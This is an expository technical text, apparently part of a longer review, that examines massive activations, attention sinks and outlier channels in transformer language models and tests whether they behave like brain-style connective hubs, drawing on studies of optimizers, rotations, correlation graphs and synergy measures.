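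These four models show that a large model can be capable without massive activations. They differ in size, data and much else, so they can't replace a matched comparison.

Kimi K3, a 2026 model with 2.8 trillion parameters, combines three changes that tend to reduce large activations. According to Rizwan and colleagues, 69 of its 93 layers use linear attention, the other 24 use gated attention, and Attention Residuals replace the simple running total. They also note that the model's technical report gives benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks or activations, so it is unknown whether K3 has any massive activations.

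### Spikes in hybrid models

Linear attention keeps a fixed-size running summary of earlier tokens and updates it at each token, which takes less compute than comparing the current token with every earlier one. It has no softmax, so a head's weights don't have to sum to one. Qiu, Huang and colleagues found that a model with only linear attention had a peak activation of 510 instead of 6,000, and a lower loss of 1.933.

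Many recent models are hybrids that combine linear attention layers with ordinary, or full, attention layers. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that the largest activations in these models peak just before each full attention layer. In models with one full attention layer in every 12, the main sink token's activations peaked at this position in at least 99.4% of cases. In one example, layer 11 wrote the spike, the token acted as a sink in layer 12, and layer 12 also cancelled most of the spike.

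In small models trained with a single full attention layer placed early, in the middle or late, the spike moved with that layer each time, which suggests that it follows the attention layer rather than a preferred depth. With more full attention layers, the values stayed higher between spikes. In one 1.3-billion-parameter design, they kept 18% of the spike's height when one layer in 12 used full attention, and 78% when one in three did. The long plateau in Llama 2 looks like the end of this progression, where every layer uses full attention and a cancelled spike would only have to be written again.

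The activations appear just before softmax attention and vanish after it, which fits a mechanism that serves softmax attention. We would not expect this pattern from a general medium of communication.

The pattern also appears in 12 released models with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters, from the Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5, Nemotron-H and Zamba2 families. Qwen3.5 shows it even though, like Qwen3-Next, it has gated attention. In Su, Sun and colleagues' own training runs, gates on the full attention layers made the spikes much smaller but left a weak peak in the same place. This is compatible with the absence of massive activations in Qwen3-Next, because a peak can be larger than its neighbours without being a thousand times the median.

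These weak peaks occur in gated models. In six hybrid models without gating, Su, Sun and colleagues zeroed the first token's four largest values before every full attention layer.

| Test | Intact | Four values zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 70.1% | 66.8% |
| Science questions (ARC-Easy) | 65.6% | 56.4% |
| Finding a planted fact, first version | 71.0% | 19.3% |
| Finding a planted fact, third version | 36.9% | 4.3% |
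| Mean of ten tests | 51.6% | 29.4% |
| Perplexity, WikiText | 11.6 | 20.1 |

In the two models tested with further controls, zeroing four random values did almost no harm. Replacing the large values with their channel's mean also reduced retrieval accuracy. This replacement suppressed the spike, so the mean evidently came from a wider range of tokens or states than the spike itself. The drop in accuracy therefore shows the effect of removing the constant and doesn't count as a pass on the second test, of whether the constant varies.

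Zeroing the spike shrinks the RMSNorm divisor, which enlarges the other channels. In another control, Su, Sun and colleagues prevented this by freezing the divisor at its normal value. Much of the damage remained, so the spike must also have a direct effect, most likely by supplying the fixed key that attracts attention.

Keeping the values large in the layers between one full attention layer and the next made the spikes last longer and raised average accuracy on four retrieval tests from 35.3% to 37.1% without retraining. The large values therefore seem to have some use in the linear layers as well.

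Of these experiments, the retrieval tests come closest to showing a hub, because the model has to move a fact from a distant part of the text to where it is needed. But the four values belong to the first token, so they are the same whichever fact the researchers insert later in the text, and the fact has to reach the answer by another route.

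## Models trained with a different optimizer or viewed in rotated coordinates

Large values in a language model concentrate in single channels, and the network's design doesn't explain why. Blocks read and write the residual stream through weight matrices that mix all the channels, so a model with 4,096 channels could just as well spread a large value over all of them. Something in training seems to cause the concentration, and the leading candidate is the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates.

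### Ruling out other causes

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 channels. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the channels exceeded a magnitude of 6 at least once in a large batch of text. To avoid relying on a threshold, they also measured kurtosis:

$$\text{Kurt}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(x-\mu)^4\right]}{\sigma^4}$$

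Here $x$ runs over the channels of one token's hidden state, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are their mean and standard deviation. If the model's features point in random directions, the channel values follow a normal distribution and the kurtosis is 3. If only one of 1,280 channels were nonzero, the kurtosis would be about 1,280.

The team first replaced LayerNorm, which has a separate gain for each channel, with a version that has one gain for all channels. The model performed as well as before, and its extreme values were, if anything, more extreme.

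Next they considered whether rounding errors could make it useful to keep large and small numbers in separate channels. They rotated the whole trained model so that each new channel was a mixture of all the old ones. The loss barely changed from 3.02, so rounding errors don't make the model depend on its original channels.

Finally, they trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. In one model, all the blocks shared a single rotation. The kurtosis in the stream was almost exactly 3, but the large values reappeared in the blocks' own coordinates, in which the weights are stored. In the other model, every read and every write had its own rotation, and the large values nearly vanished from both the stream and the blocks' coordinates. Both models reached about the same loss as the ordinary one.

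The second model is relevant to the fourth test for a connective core, which is whether comparable models without the units perform worse. It had no outlier channels and predicted text equally well. However, kurtosis measures only how a token's values are distributed over the channels, so the model could still have had a few dominant directions that don't line up with any channel.

### Adam and Muon

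Elhage and colleagues were left with Adam, the standard optimizer for language models. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of the squared gradient, then takes the step

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. Because every weight has its own divisor, the step depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose the first gradient for two weights is (3, 4). Adam divides each number by its own size and moves both weights by $\eta$, in the direction (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam moves only along the new first axis, which is the direction (0.6, 0.8) in the old coordinates. Plain gradient descent would take the same step either way.

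Muon, a newer optimizer, treats each weight matrix as a whole. As *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) puts the difference, Adam rescales individual parameters and Muon rescales the singular directions of the gradient matrix. Muon factors the averaged gradient $M$ into two sets of perpendicular directions, $U$ and $V$, and the strengths $\Sigma$ that connect them, then discards the strengths:

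$$M=U\Sigma V^\top\;\mapsto\;UV^\top$$

Rotating the channels by a matrix $R$ turns $M$ into $RM=(RU)\Sigma V^\top$, so the step becomes $RUV^\top$. This is the original step in the new coordinates, so Muon's update rule does not single out any channel.

Adam can treat channels differently, but this doesn't explain why it would concentrate large values in a few of them. Elhage and colleagues identified Adam by ruling out other explanations, and they say another mechanism could be involved.

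### Training without outliers

Suspicion of Adam led to variants such as OrthoAdam, which applies Adam's scaling in rotated coordinates. Most attempts to prevent outliers stopped at models with under a billion parameters or 100 billion training tokens, according to Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. They trained Llama-type models with 1.4 billion parameters and made three changes:

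1. Muon trains the weight matrices inside the network. Adam still trains the embeddings, the vectors that represent the vocabulary, because Muon is slow on such large matrices.
2. Each normalization step has one learned gain instead of one per channel.
3. An extra learned matrix after the input embeddings, and another before the output, mix the channels so that outliers from the embeddings can't spread.

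They tested the changes separately on 100 billion tokens. Excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3, and the scores are averages over ten benchmarks.

| Training | Excess kurtosis | Score at 16 bits | Score at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 41.5 | 26.5 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | 1,575.12 | 41.5 | 29.4 |
| Muon throughout | 361.35 | 41.0 | 26.3 |
| Muon and single gain | 66.69 | 41.8 | 36.6 |
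| Muon and embedding matrices | 703.23 | 40.0 | 31.0 |
| All three changes | 0.04 | 41.4 | 37.9 |

Switching the optimizer inside the network from Adam to Muon lowered excess kurtosis by only 13%. Adding the single gain then lowered the remaining excess kurtosis by 96%, so the normalization gains matter a great deal. But Elhage and colleagues used a single gain with Adam and still found outliers, so neither change is enough by itself to remove them. Large values seem to concentrate in single channels if any part of the model favours individual channels. Park and colleagues did not include a run with Adam and both of the other changes, which would show how much Muon contributes.

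They then trained two models on a trillion tokens each, one with Adam and one with all three changes. The model with the changes stayed free of outliers. At 4 bits it scored 35.7 on average, while the Adam model scored 26.5 and was close to guessing on most of the multiple-choice tests.

Without quantization the order reverses, and the Adam model scores 45.9 against 44.4 for the outlier-safe model. The Adam model is ahead on nine of the ten benchmarks. On a strict reading of the fourth test, this counts slightly in favour of the outliers. *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?* (2024) also found that clipped softmax, a change to attention that prevents outliers, lowered performance at full precision. But Park and colleagues compare only one run of each kind, and the runs differ in optimizer, learning rate and architecture, so the missing outliers may not explain the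 1.5-point gap.

The attention sinks remained, as they did in models with changed normalization. In the Adam model's sink heads, a few channels of the queries and keys held very large values, and most tokens received strongly negative attention scores. In the outlier-safe model, many channels contributed to the scores, which were more balanced. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so both patterns can direct attention to the first token.

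The outlier-safe model may still have a spike. If its first token had a huge hidden state spread evenly over the channels, kurtosis computed within that token would be close to 3. Kurtosis pooled over many tokens would reveal the spike, but only if computed before normalization, which brings every token's hidden state to a common length. Park and colleagues' definition doesn't make clear which of these they measured. Their checkpoints are public, so a simple check would be to compare the length of the first token's hidden state with that of other tokens.

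### Other optimizers complicate the account

Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outliers*, compared six optimizers on models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters and tuned the learning rate separately for each. Muon had the lowest ratio of the largest value to the median near the end of the network, as the theory predicts.

Shampoo had the highest ratio, although it should have had fewer outliers than Adam if per-weight scaling were their main source. Shampoo also works on whole matrices, and Park and colleagues note that its update becomes the same as Muon's if it keeps no history of past gradients. Vlassis and colleagues measured the ratio near the output, where the late layers of most models have already cancelled the spikes, so it describes outlier features there and may not apply to massive activations.

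Muon also gave the best accuracy without quantization at every size from 350 million parameters up. At 1.5 billion, it averaged 69.2% on three benchmarks, against 67.9% for AdamW, the usual version of Adam. Since Muon had the mildest outliers and produced the best models here, the 1.5 points that Park and colleagues' model lost seem less likely to result from its lack of outliers.

Vlassis and colleagues found a different ranking when they took models that had reached the same loss and quantized them to 4 bits. At 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy was 63.9% with Shampoo, 62.5% with AdamW and only 47.8% with Muon. Neither the ratio nor kurtosis predicted the damage, which also depends on how rounding errors build up from layer to layer. There is a hint of this in Park and colleagues' results, where using Muon throughout gave a much lower kurtosis than using it with Adam, but a worse score at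 4 bits.

More developers are adopting the Muon optimizer for large models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models that use it or a variant.

### Ordinary settings change the size of the spike

Sun, Canziani and colleagues varied Adam's settings one at a time in their 7-billion-parameter models. One setting, weight decay, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Another, $\beta_2$, controls how long past squared gradients influence Adam's updates.

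| Change from the standard settings | Peak activation | Sink heads | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| No weight decay | 12,275 | 33.8% | 10.4 |
| Learning rate × ¼ | 1,447 | 18.6% | 11.8 |
| Learning rate × 2 | 3,773 | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| Learning rate × 4 | 2,723 | 39.2% | 10.2 |
| Shorter memory ($\beta_2=0.9$) | 2,832 | 49.0% | 10.1 |
| Longer memory ($\beta_2=0.999$) | 1,855 | 20.9% | 10.7 |
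| Twice as many training tokens | 1,848 | 63.3% | 9.5 |

The peak activation varies more than eightfold across the models in the table and doesn't track their quality. Removing weight decay more than triples the peak and slightly worsens perplexity, while doubling the training data halves the peak and gives the best model. The peak's size has little effect on quality because normalization cancels most of a spike's growth.

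Narrower attention heads also shrink the spike. With 32 heads in every model, reducing the entries per head from 128 to 8 lowered the peak from 3,818 to 291 and left only 4.1% of the heads as sinks. The narrower models also performed worse, with perplexity rising to 11.3, so the comparison can't separate the loss of the spike from the loss of capacity.

The weight decay result seems to contradict *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), in which Dong, Fan and colleagues argue that weight decay promotes outliers. They propose that it gradually aligns the gate and up vectors of feed-forward neurons, which turns the neurons into amplifiers. They observed this alignment rising steadily during training, but that doesn't show that weight decay caused it.

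Both claims could be true. Weight decay penalizes long vectors, so it favors alignment, which gives more amplification for the same length. But it also limits how long the vectors can grow, so removing it could produce amplifiers that are stronger even though they are less well aligned.

### When the large values appear

In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) followed the nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, through 143,000 training steps. At saved checkpoints, they measured the ratio of each layer's largest activation to its median activation, averaged over ten texts.

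No model had massive activations before training. In most middle layers, the ratio then climbed quickly at first, more and more slowly later, and was still rising when training ended. In the first few layers and the last one or two, it peaked early, usually within 60,000 steps, and then declined. The final ratios were 83 in the smallest model, 2,350 at 1.4 billion parameters and 3,200 at 12 billion, so the smallest model never reached the usual threshold of 1,000.

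One formula fits both patterns:

$$f(t)=A\,e^{-\lambda x_t}\ln x_t+K,\qquad x_t=\gamma t+t_0$$

Here $t$ is the training step. With $\lambda=0$ the curve rises logarithmically, and with a larger $\lambda$ it peaks and falls. On average the formula accounts for 98.4% of the variation over time, but a close fit is easier to get because each layer has its own five fitted parameters and most of the curves are smooth. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues have no theory of why the ratio should follow this formula.

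Dong and colleagues tracked outliers during the training of models with 1.3 and 1.7 billion parameters. The largest values moved from channel to channel in the first few thousand steps and later stayed in a small, fixed set of channels. Chance may therefore partly determine which channels hold the outliers. This suggests that nothing about a channel itself makes it suited to being a hub, but it isn't evidence against hubs, since one could form in any channel.

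In a model with an extra learned multiplier before normalization, Qiu, Huang and colleagues found that outliers surged in the first tenth of training, then shrank rapidly. They suggest that the outliers did the rescaling until the multipliers grew large enough to take over.

### Rotating the channels away

A trained model's channels can change without any further training. Let $R$ be a rotation, an orthogonal matrix that preserves lengths and angles. RMSNorm's learned gains can be folded into the weight matrices that follow it, and what remains divides a hidden state only by its length. Rotating before or after this step therefore gives the same result:

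$$\text{RMSNorm}(Rx)=R\,\text{RMSNorm}(x)$$

Now rotate every hidden state, replace each matrix $W$ that reads from the residual stream by $WR^\top$, and multiply each matrix that writes to it by $R$. A reading block then computes

$$WR^\top\,\text{RMSNorm}(Rx)=WR^\top R\,\text{RMSNorm}(x)=W\,\text{RMSNorm}(x)$$

which is what it computed before. Every prediction stays the same, apart from rounding, but the channels hold entirely different numbers.

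Take the two average spikes on the first token of Llama-2-7B, 2,557 and −1,507. A Hadamard matrix with 4,096 channels has entries of $+\tfrac1{64}$ and $-\tfrac1{64}$, so each new channel receives both spikes divided by 64, with varying signs. There are only two possible magnitudes:

$$\frac{2557+1507}{64}=63.5\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{2557-1507}{64}\approx16.4$$

Half of the channels get the first magnitude and half get the second, each with a small contribution from the ordinary values. None exceeds 100, so by the usual definition the model no longer has any massive activations. The hidden state's length is still about 2,970, and the RMSNorm divisor is still 46.4.

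Zeroing any one of the new channels would remove less than 0.05% of the token's squared length, so a search that zeroes channels one by one would probably find none that stands out, even though the network makes exactly the same predictions as before the rotation. The rotation also spreads out the super weight, turning a down-projection entry of 1 into 4,096 entries of about 0.016, each the size of an ordinary weight.

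QuaRot, a 2024 quantization method, rotates a model before rounding its numbers. Park and colleagues used several methods to quantize their Adam-trained model to 4 bits. Perplexity was 14,476 with simple rounding, 3,723 with GPTQ, which chooses the rounded weights more carefully, and 16.6 with QuaRot. For their outlier-safe model, it was 45.9, 14.3 and 14.4 respectively. Most of the harm outliers do to quantization therefore comes from the coordinates rather than from what the model computes.

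Brain regions are physical objects joined by fibres, so unlike a model's channels, they can't be replaced by mixtures of one another while leaving the wiring intact. A giant channel is a poor counterpart to a hub region because it depends partly on the coordinates we use to describe the model.

The argument doesn't apply directly to designs that treat each channel separately, such as DynamicTanh or a gate on each channel after normalization. It also doesn't extend to the feed-forward neurons, because SiLU acts on each neuron separately and would give different results if the neurons were mixed. In a rotated Llama-2-7B, neuron 7890 still writes the spike, and removing that neuron would do the same damage as in the original model.

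### A hub could be a direction

A defender of the hub hypothesis can reply that the hub was never a channel. It could be a direction in the space of hidden states, which rotation turns but doesn't destroy. The two spikes in Llama-2-7B point along

$$v=\frac{(2557,\,-1507)}{2968}\approx(0.86,\,-0.51)$$

in their two channels. In the rotated model the same direction has small entries in every channel, but the first token still extends about 2,968 units along it. The direction that spike tokens share and the one that triggers the feed-forward block survive in the same way.

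The reply is sound, but it doesn't improve the case for massive activations, because the first three tests give the same results when applied to a direction. Removing the component along $v$ is the same as zeroing both spikes, so it would still wreck the model. Setting that component to its average would still be harmless. The direction would also have as few writers as before.

The fourth test becomes harder to apply, because a model without large channels may still have dominant directions. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) measured this in GPT-2 Medium, which has 1,024 channels. Muon spread the hidden states over more directions than Adam did, but the ten strongest directions still held about 73% of the energy. Hidden spikes are a less likely explanation for the gated models, because most of their attention sinks disappeared along with the large values.

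Other directions may be better candidates than $v$. In a 2026 LessWrong post, Guda set aside the direction that represents the model's predicted token and found the few remaining directions along which the hidden state varied most between prompts. At every generation step, Guda then used a fixed random rotation to scramble the hidden state within these directions at about 70% of the network's depth. The text diverged from the original at token 1.2 on average. Scrambling 12 random directions instead changed the text only at about token 23.

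Unlike zeroing, this intervention preserves the hidden state's length, so a change in the normalization divisor can't explain the effect. By definition, the directions also vary with the prompt, whereas a constant spike does not. But random directions are a weak control because they hold much less of the variation, so scrambling them moves the hidden state less. A fairer test would scramble both sets of directions so that the hidden state moves equally far.

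When Guda scrambled the high-variance directions only once, in an early layer, later layers restored them to within about a degree in most models. Those later layers must therefore write to the directions, using information held elsewhere. This makes the directions more like a hub than a spike written by a single block would be. The third test still requires finding out how many different heads and feed-forward blocks write to the directions, and which ones respond when the directions change.

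## Units picked out by their connections instead of their size

Most of the searches described so far started from unusually large values or from the damage caused by removing a unit. Neuroscientists looking for hubs start from the connections instead. If starting from connections led to the same units in a language model, the case for massive activations as hubs would be much stronger.

### Channels that rise and fall together

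Every block can read from and write to every channel, so the wiring can't show which channels are well connected. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, borrowed a substitute from brain imaging, where two regions count as functionally connected if their activity rises and falls together. In a language model, the tokens of a text take the place of time. Let $x_{i,k}$ be the value of channel $i$ on token $k$, and $\bar x_i$ its average over the text. The link between two channels is the correlation of their values, and a channel's degree $d_i$ adds up the strengths of all its links:

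$$a_{ij}=\frac{\sum_k (x_{i,k}-\bar x_i)(x_{j,k}-\bar x_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (x_{i,k}-\bar x_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (x_{j,k}-\bar x_j)^2}},\qquad d_i=\sum_j|a_{ij}|$$

They used texts of 256 to 1,024 tokens and defined hubs as the 50 channels with the highest degree. Nearly 40 of the 50 were hubs in every sample.

In a January 2026 revision, Zheng and colleagues zeroed the best-connected 1% of channels in five Qwen2.5 models and tested the models on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam.

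| Model | Accuracy lost | Original accuracy, if the model ended up guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 45.4% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57.5% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.8% | 82.8% |

Zeroing the 1% of channels with the largest activations cost at least 20%, and zeroing a random 1% cost less than 1%.

The paper doesn't state whether these losses are percentage points or shares of the original score, but its pruning experiment suggests they are shares. In that experiment, the 1.5-billion-parameter model kept just over 51% accuracy after a drop of 11.73%. If that drop is a share, the model started at about 58%, and losing 57.5% of that would leave about 25%, the score expected from guessing. If the drop is in points, the model started at about 63%, and losing 57.5 points would leave it far below chance.

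The last column of the table is a calculation from the losses, not a result from the paper. It gives the score each model would have started from if removing its hubs reduced it to guessing, and these are ordinary scores for models of these sizes. So the larger models probably lost more because they started from higher scores, not because they depend more on their hubs.

Ranking channels by activation size is a better control than choosing them at random, and the result suggests that degree measures something other than activation size. But Zheng and colleagues don't report how many channels appear on both lists. The 1% is only 9 channels in the smallest model and 51 in the largest, so a few shared channels with massive activations could account for much of the damage.

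### How one token can create a hub

Correlation is very sensitive to a single extreme point, and a massive activation is about as extreme as a point can be. The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that two channels hold the values $S_A$ and $S_B$ on the first of $n$ tokens, and unrelated noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on all the others. Their correlation is then about

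$$r\approx\frac{S_A S_B}{\sqrt{(S_A^2+n\sigma^2)(S_B^2+n\sigma^2)}}$$

With 256 tokens and noise of standard deviation 0.5, $n\sigma^2$ is 64. If one channel reaches 2,500 on the first token and the other only 20, their correlation is $20/\sqrt{464}\approx0.93$, even though neither channel affects the other. Without the first token, the correlation would be zero on average and would typically differ from zero by only about 0.06 by chance.

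A group of such channels would look like a set of hubs. If 50 of a model's 3,584 channels reached 20 on the first token and the rest held only noise, each of the 50 would correlate with the other 49 at about 0.86. This would raise its degree from about 180, the total from chance correlations alone, to about 220, so all 50 would rank above every other channel.

The paper's formula runs over all tokens, starting with the first, and the paper does not mention excluding the first. The graphs for the larger models also come from a middle layer, such as layer 14 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the spike in that model forms well before that layer and lasts almost to the end.

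This confound would also explain why the hubs recur, because massive activations occur in the same few channels across texts. It might also explain why choosing channels by degree does more damage than choosing them by size. If the size ranking averages over tokens, it favours channels that are steadily large. Calculating a correlation subtracts each channel's mean, which removes any steady level, so the degree ranking favours channels that spike once.

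The more channels are moderately large on the first token, the more the confound matters. A channel that reaches only 0.5 there would correlate with the spike at about 0.06, no more than chance. Recomputing the hubs without the first token would settle how much the confound matters, as would using rank correlations, which limit the influence of any one point.

The experiment doesn't address the second test for a connective core either. A channel can have a high degree even though its spike is nearly the same in every text, because the spike varies enormously between the tokens of each text. Zheng and colleagues only set the hubs to zero, which removes this constant spike along with anything else the channels carry.

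Some of their other results can't come from spikes. A small neural network given only the correlation graph could estimate how well the model would predict the text. In Pythia-160M, this already worked to a lesser degree after 8 of 143,000 training steps, when the model's perplexity was still about 43,000. Massive activations had not formed by then, but a useful division of labour had not formed either. The correlations probably also reflect simple properties of the text, such as how often words repeat.

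### Hubs in models that read images

In *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models*, He, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) applied the method to models that answer questions about pictures. They compared the best-connected 1% of channels with the 1% that had the largest activations. The best-connected channels recurred more consistently from one picture to the next, and zeroing them did more harm in both models tested. They describe the graph as a map of correlations rather than a literal wiring diagram, and don't treat the recurrence as direct evidence that the hubs mediate between vision and language.

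Mixing pictures and text adds another possible confound. Suppose half the tokens come from the picture and half from the question, and two channels average 1 on picture tokens and −1 on text tokens, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.5. They correlate at $1/(1+0.25)=0.8$ only because both have different averages on pictures and text. When He and colleagues built separate graphs for picture tokens and text tokens, the hubs were less stable than in the combined graph, as we would expect from this confound.

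Even so, some of these hubs are probably not massive activations. Five hub channels in Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a strong effect in layer 0, but in the Qwen2.5 text models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced, the spike forms several layers later. Even small changes in the hubs' size, up or down, also clearly reduced accuracy, whereas Qin and colleagues found that halving the critical neurons in two 70-billion-parameter models did little harm.

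The closest experiment to the second test was on pairs of strongly linked channels. He et al. replaced one channel's values with its partner's values, its partner's values with the sign reversed, or random numbers. Copying the partner's values did little harm, random numbers did moderate harm, and reversed values did the most. The model therefore depends on the channel roughly tracking its partner, but random numbers also add noise, so they may do more harm than an average value would.

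The result also shows that the two channels carry much the same information. A channel with many such links may carry one of many copies of a signal rather than combine different signals.

### Groups of neurons that work together

Independent component analysis, another method from brain imaging, is used to look for groups instead of individual hubs. It separates a mixture of signals into sources that are as independent as possible. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the outputs of the feed-forward blocks. In GPT-2, masking ten groups that contained less than 2% of these outputs cut accuracy at sorting news articles from 86.1% to 55.6%. Masking a random 15% of the outputs cut it only to 84.9%.

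The damage came mostly from a few groups. Masking one group of 36 outputs alone lowered accuracy to 57.5%, while masking another of 72 left it at 84.7%. The size of the signals may also have influenced the selection, because the algorithm Liu and colleagues used searches for signals whose values are far from a normal distribution, and a signal with one enormous spike fits that description. They didn't compare the harmful groups with known outlier channels.

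Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) avoided the first-token problem in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* by examining only the last token of each prompt. They ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and scored each feed-forward neuron by its activation times its gradient, an estimate of its influence on the predicted word. They linked two neurons if both ranked in the top five of their layers more often than expected from their individual frequencies. A clustering algorithm then divided the resulting graph into communities of up to 128 neurons.

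Many of these communities have a recognizable function. One consists of six neurons in six layers and favours words that begin with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues measured its importance with KL divergence, which is 0 if the predictions stay the same and grows as they change. When they removed the six neurons, the median divergence after "an" was 4.99, while removing six random neurons changed most predictions very little. When they kept the six, along with four neurons that are active on many prompts, and removed the other 86,000 or so in those layers, the median was only 0.053.

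The specialised parts that a hub would need to connect therefore seem to exist, at least for some tasks. The communities explained the contribution of at least one layer in 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline.

The search was not designed to find hubs. The algorithm puts each neuron in only one community at a time, although a hub should belong to several. The correction for frequency also weakens the links of neurons that are active in nearly every task. Shilov and colleagues set aside 17 neurons that were among the most influential in their layers on more than 20% of prompts. These neurons are natural candidates for hubs.

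In the experiment with "an", the four set-aside neurons in the tested layers were not enough on their own. When they were the only ones left in those layers, the median divergence was 3.15. The experiment did not include removing only those four. Zeroing all 17, and separately setting them to their averages, would apply the first two tests for a connective core to units that nobody chose for their size.

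The neurons that write a massive activation are unlikely to be among the 17, because they produce their extreme values on the first token rather than the last. The search could miss them even if they were essential to the model.

### Synergy and redundancy

A connective core should combine different pieces of information, and correlation can't show whether it does. Two channels that carry the same signal are highly correlated but combine nothing. In January 2026, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reported a synergistic core based on a measure intended to distinguish combined information from duplicated information.

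Suppose two people each toss a coin, and you want to know whether the coins match. One coin tells you nothing, but the two together give the answer. This is synergy, information that several sources provide only jointly. If instead two people read the same thermometer, either reading is enough, and the information is redundant. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, set out how to divide the information that two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ hold about a target $Y$:

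$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=\text{Red}+\text{Un}_1+\text{Un}_2+\text{Syn}$$

Here $I$ measures, in bits, how much the sources reduce uncertainty about the target, and $\text{Un}_1$ and $\text{Un}_2$ are the information that only the first source or only the second provides. Standard information theory gives only three equations for these four unknowns: the one for $I(X_1,X_2;Y)$, $I(X_1;Y)=\text{Red}+\text{Un}_1$ and $I(X_2;Y)=\text{Red}+\text{Un}_2$. Researchers therefore have to add a definition of redundancy, and a common choice is the smaller of $I(X_1;Y)$ and $I(X_2;Y)$.

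Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues measured an attention head's activity by the length of its output vector. They recorded this for each of the 100 tokens a model generated in response to each of 60 prompts. For every pair of heads, they estimated how much information the pair's activity on one token carried about its activity on the next, and how much of that information was synergistic or redundant. They averaged these values over all of each head's pairs, ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and took the difference between the two ranks.

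In Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, heads in the middle layers had mostly synergistic relations, while those in the early and late layers had mostly redundant ones. DeepSeek-V2-Lite showed the same pattern when its experts were analyzed instead of its heads. The pattern is absent from randomly initialized networks and from the earliest checkpoints of Pythia-1B, where it emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it. But massive activations also develop during training, so we can't use this history to tell a useful core from a by-product.

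The definition of redundancy raises a more serious doubt. If two heads each carry one bit about a different half of a two-bit target, they share no information and neither needs the other, but the usual rule counts one bit as redundant and one as synergistic. In the study, the target is the next activity of both heads, so two heads that each predict only their own future could also score as synergistic. The middle layers may therefore contain heads that work independently as well as heads that combine information.

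Riedl and Rosas (Rosas also co-wrote the original study) note that the theory doesn't determine which parts, target or redundancy measure to use. They add that the study measures only pairs of heads, so it can't detect synergy that requires three or more. Repeating the ranking with a different redundancy measure would show how much the core depends on the measure used.

### What happens without the core

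Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues switched off heads or experts one after another, starting with the most synergistic, and compared this with using five random orders. They measured how far the predictions moved from the intact model's on text the intact model had generated. In all four models, switching off the most synergistic units first changed the predictions more than the random orders did.

They also added random noise to the weights of the most synergistic 25% of heads and tested the models on MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. Accuracy fell more than when they added noise to a random 25% of heads, and it fell least when they added noise to the most redundant 25%.

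These controls match the number and kind of units but not their layers. The most synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, while random ones can be anywhere, so the result could reflect the importance of those layers. Choosing random heads from the same layers would be a fairer control. Switching heads off or adding noise to them doesn't apply the second test.

The core passes the first test for a connective core less clearly than massive activations do, because it consists of a quarter of the heads instead of a handful of values. It has a stronger case on the third test. When Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used synergy as the strength of a link, the network had shorter paths between nodes than the redundancy network, which divided more clearly into modules. This resembles the brain, but the links are statistical relations and don't show that one head uses another's output.

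A training experiment by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues adds some support. They fine-tuned only half the heads of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Over five runs of each kind, training the more synergistic half improved mathematics scores significantly more than training the redundant half or a random half. With supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference. The experiment suggests that the synergistic heads are useful places to make changes. It isn't the fourth test, which requires a comparable model that never develops the core.

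### Where the core meets the spike

The synergistic core and massive activations involve different kinds of unit in different layers. Early feed-forward blocks usually write the spike, while the core consists mostly of middle-layer attention heads, which read the spike token. The study examined no feed-forward blocks except the experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so it could not have identified the neurons that write the spike.

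The spike could still influence which heads appear synergistic. The more attention a head gives to a spike token, the shorter its output vector, and Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues recorded that length. Some of the variation they measured may therefore come from heads shifting attention to and from the first token. The spike would then act as a fixed reference that lets the heads vary, without carrying any of the information they combine.

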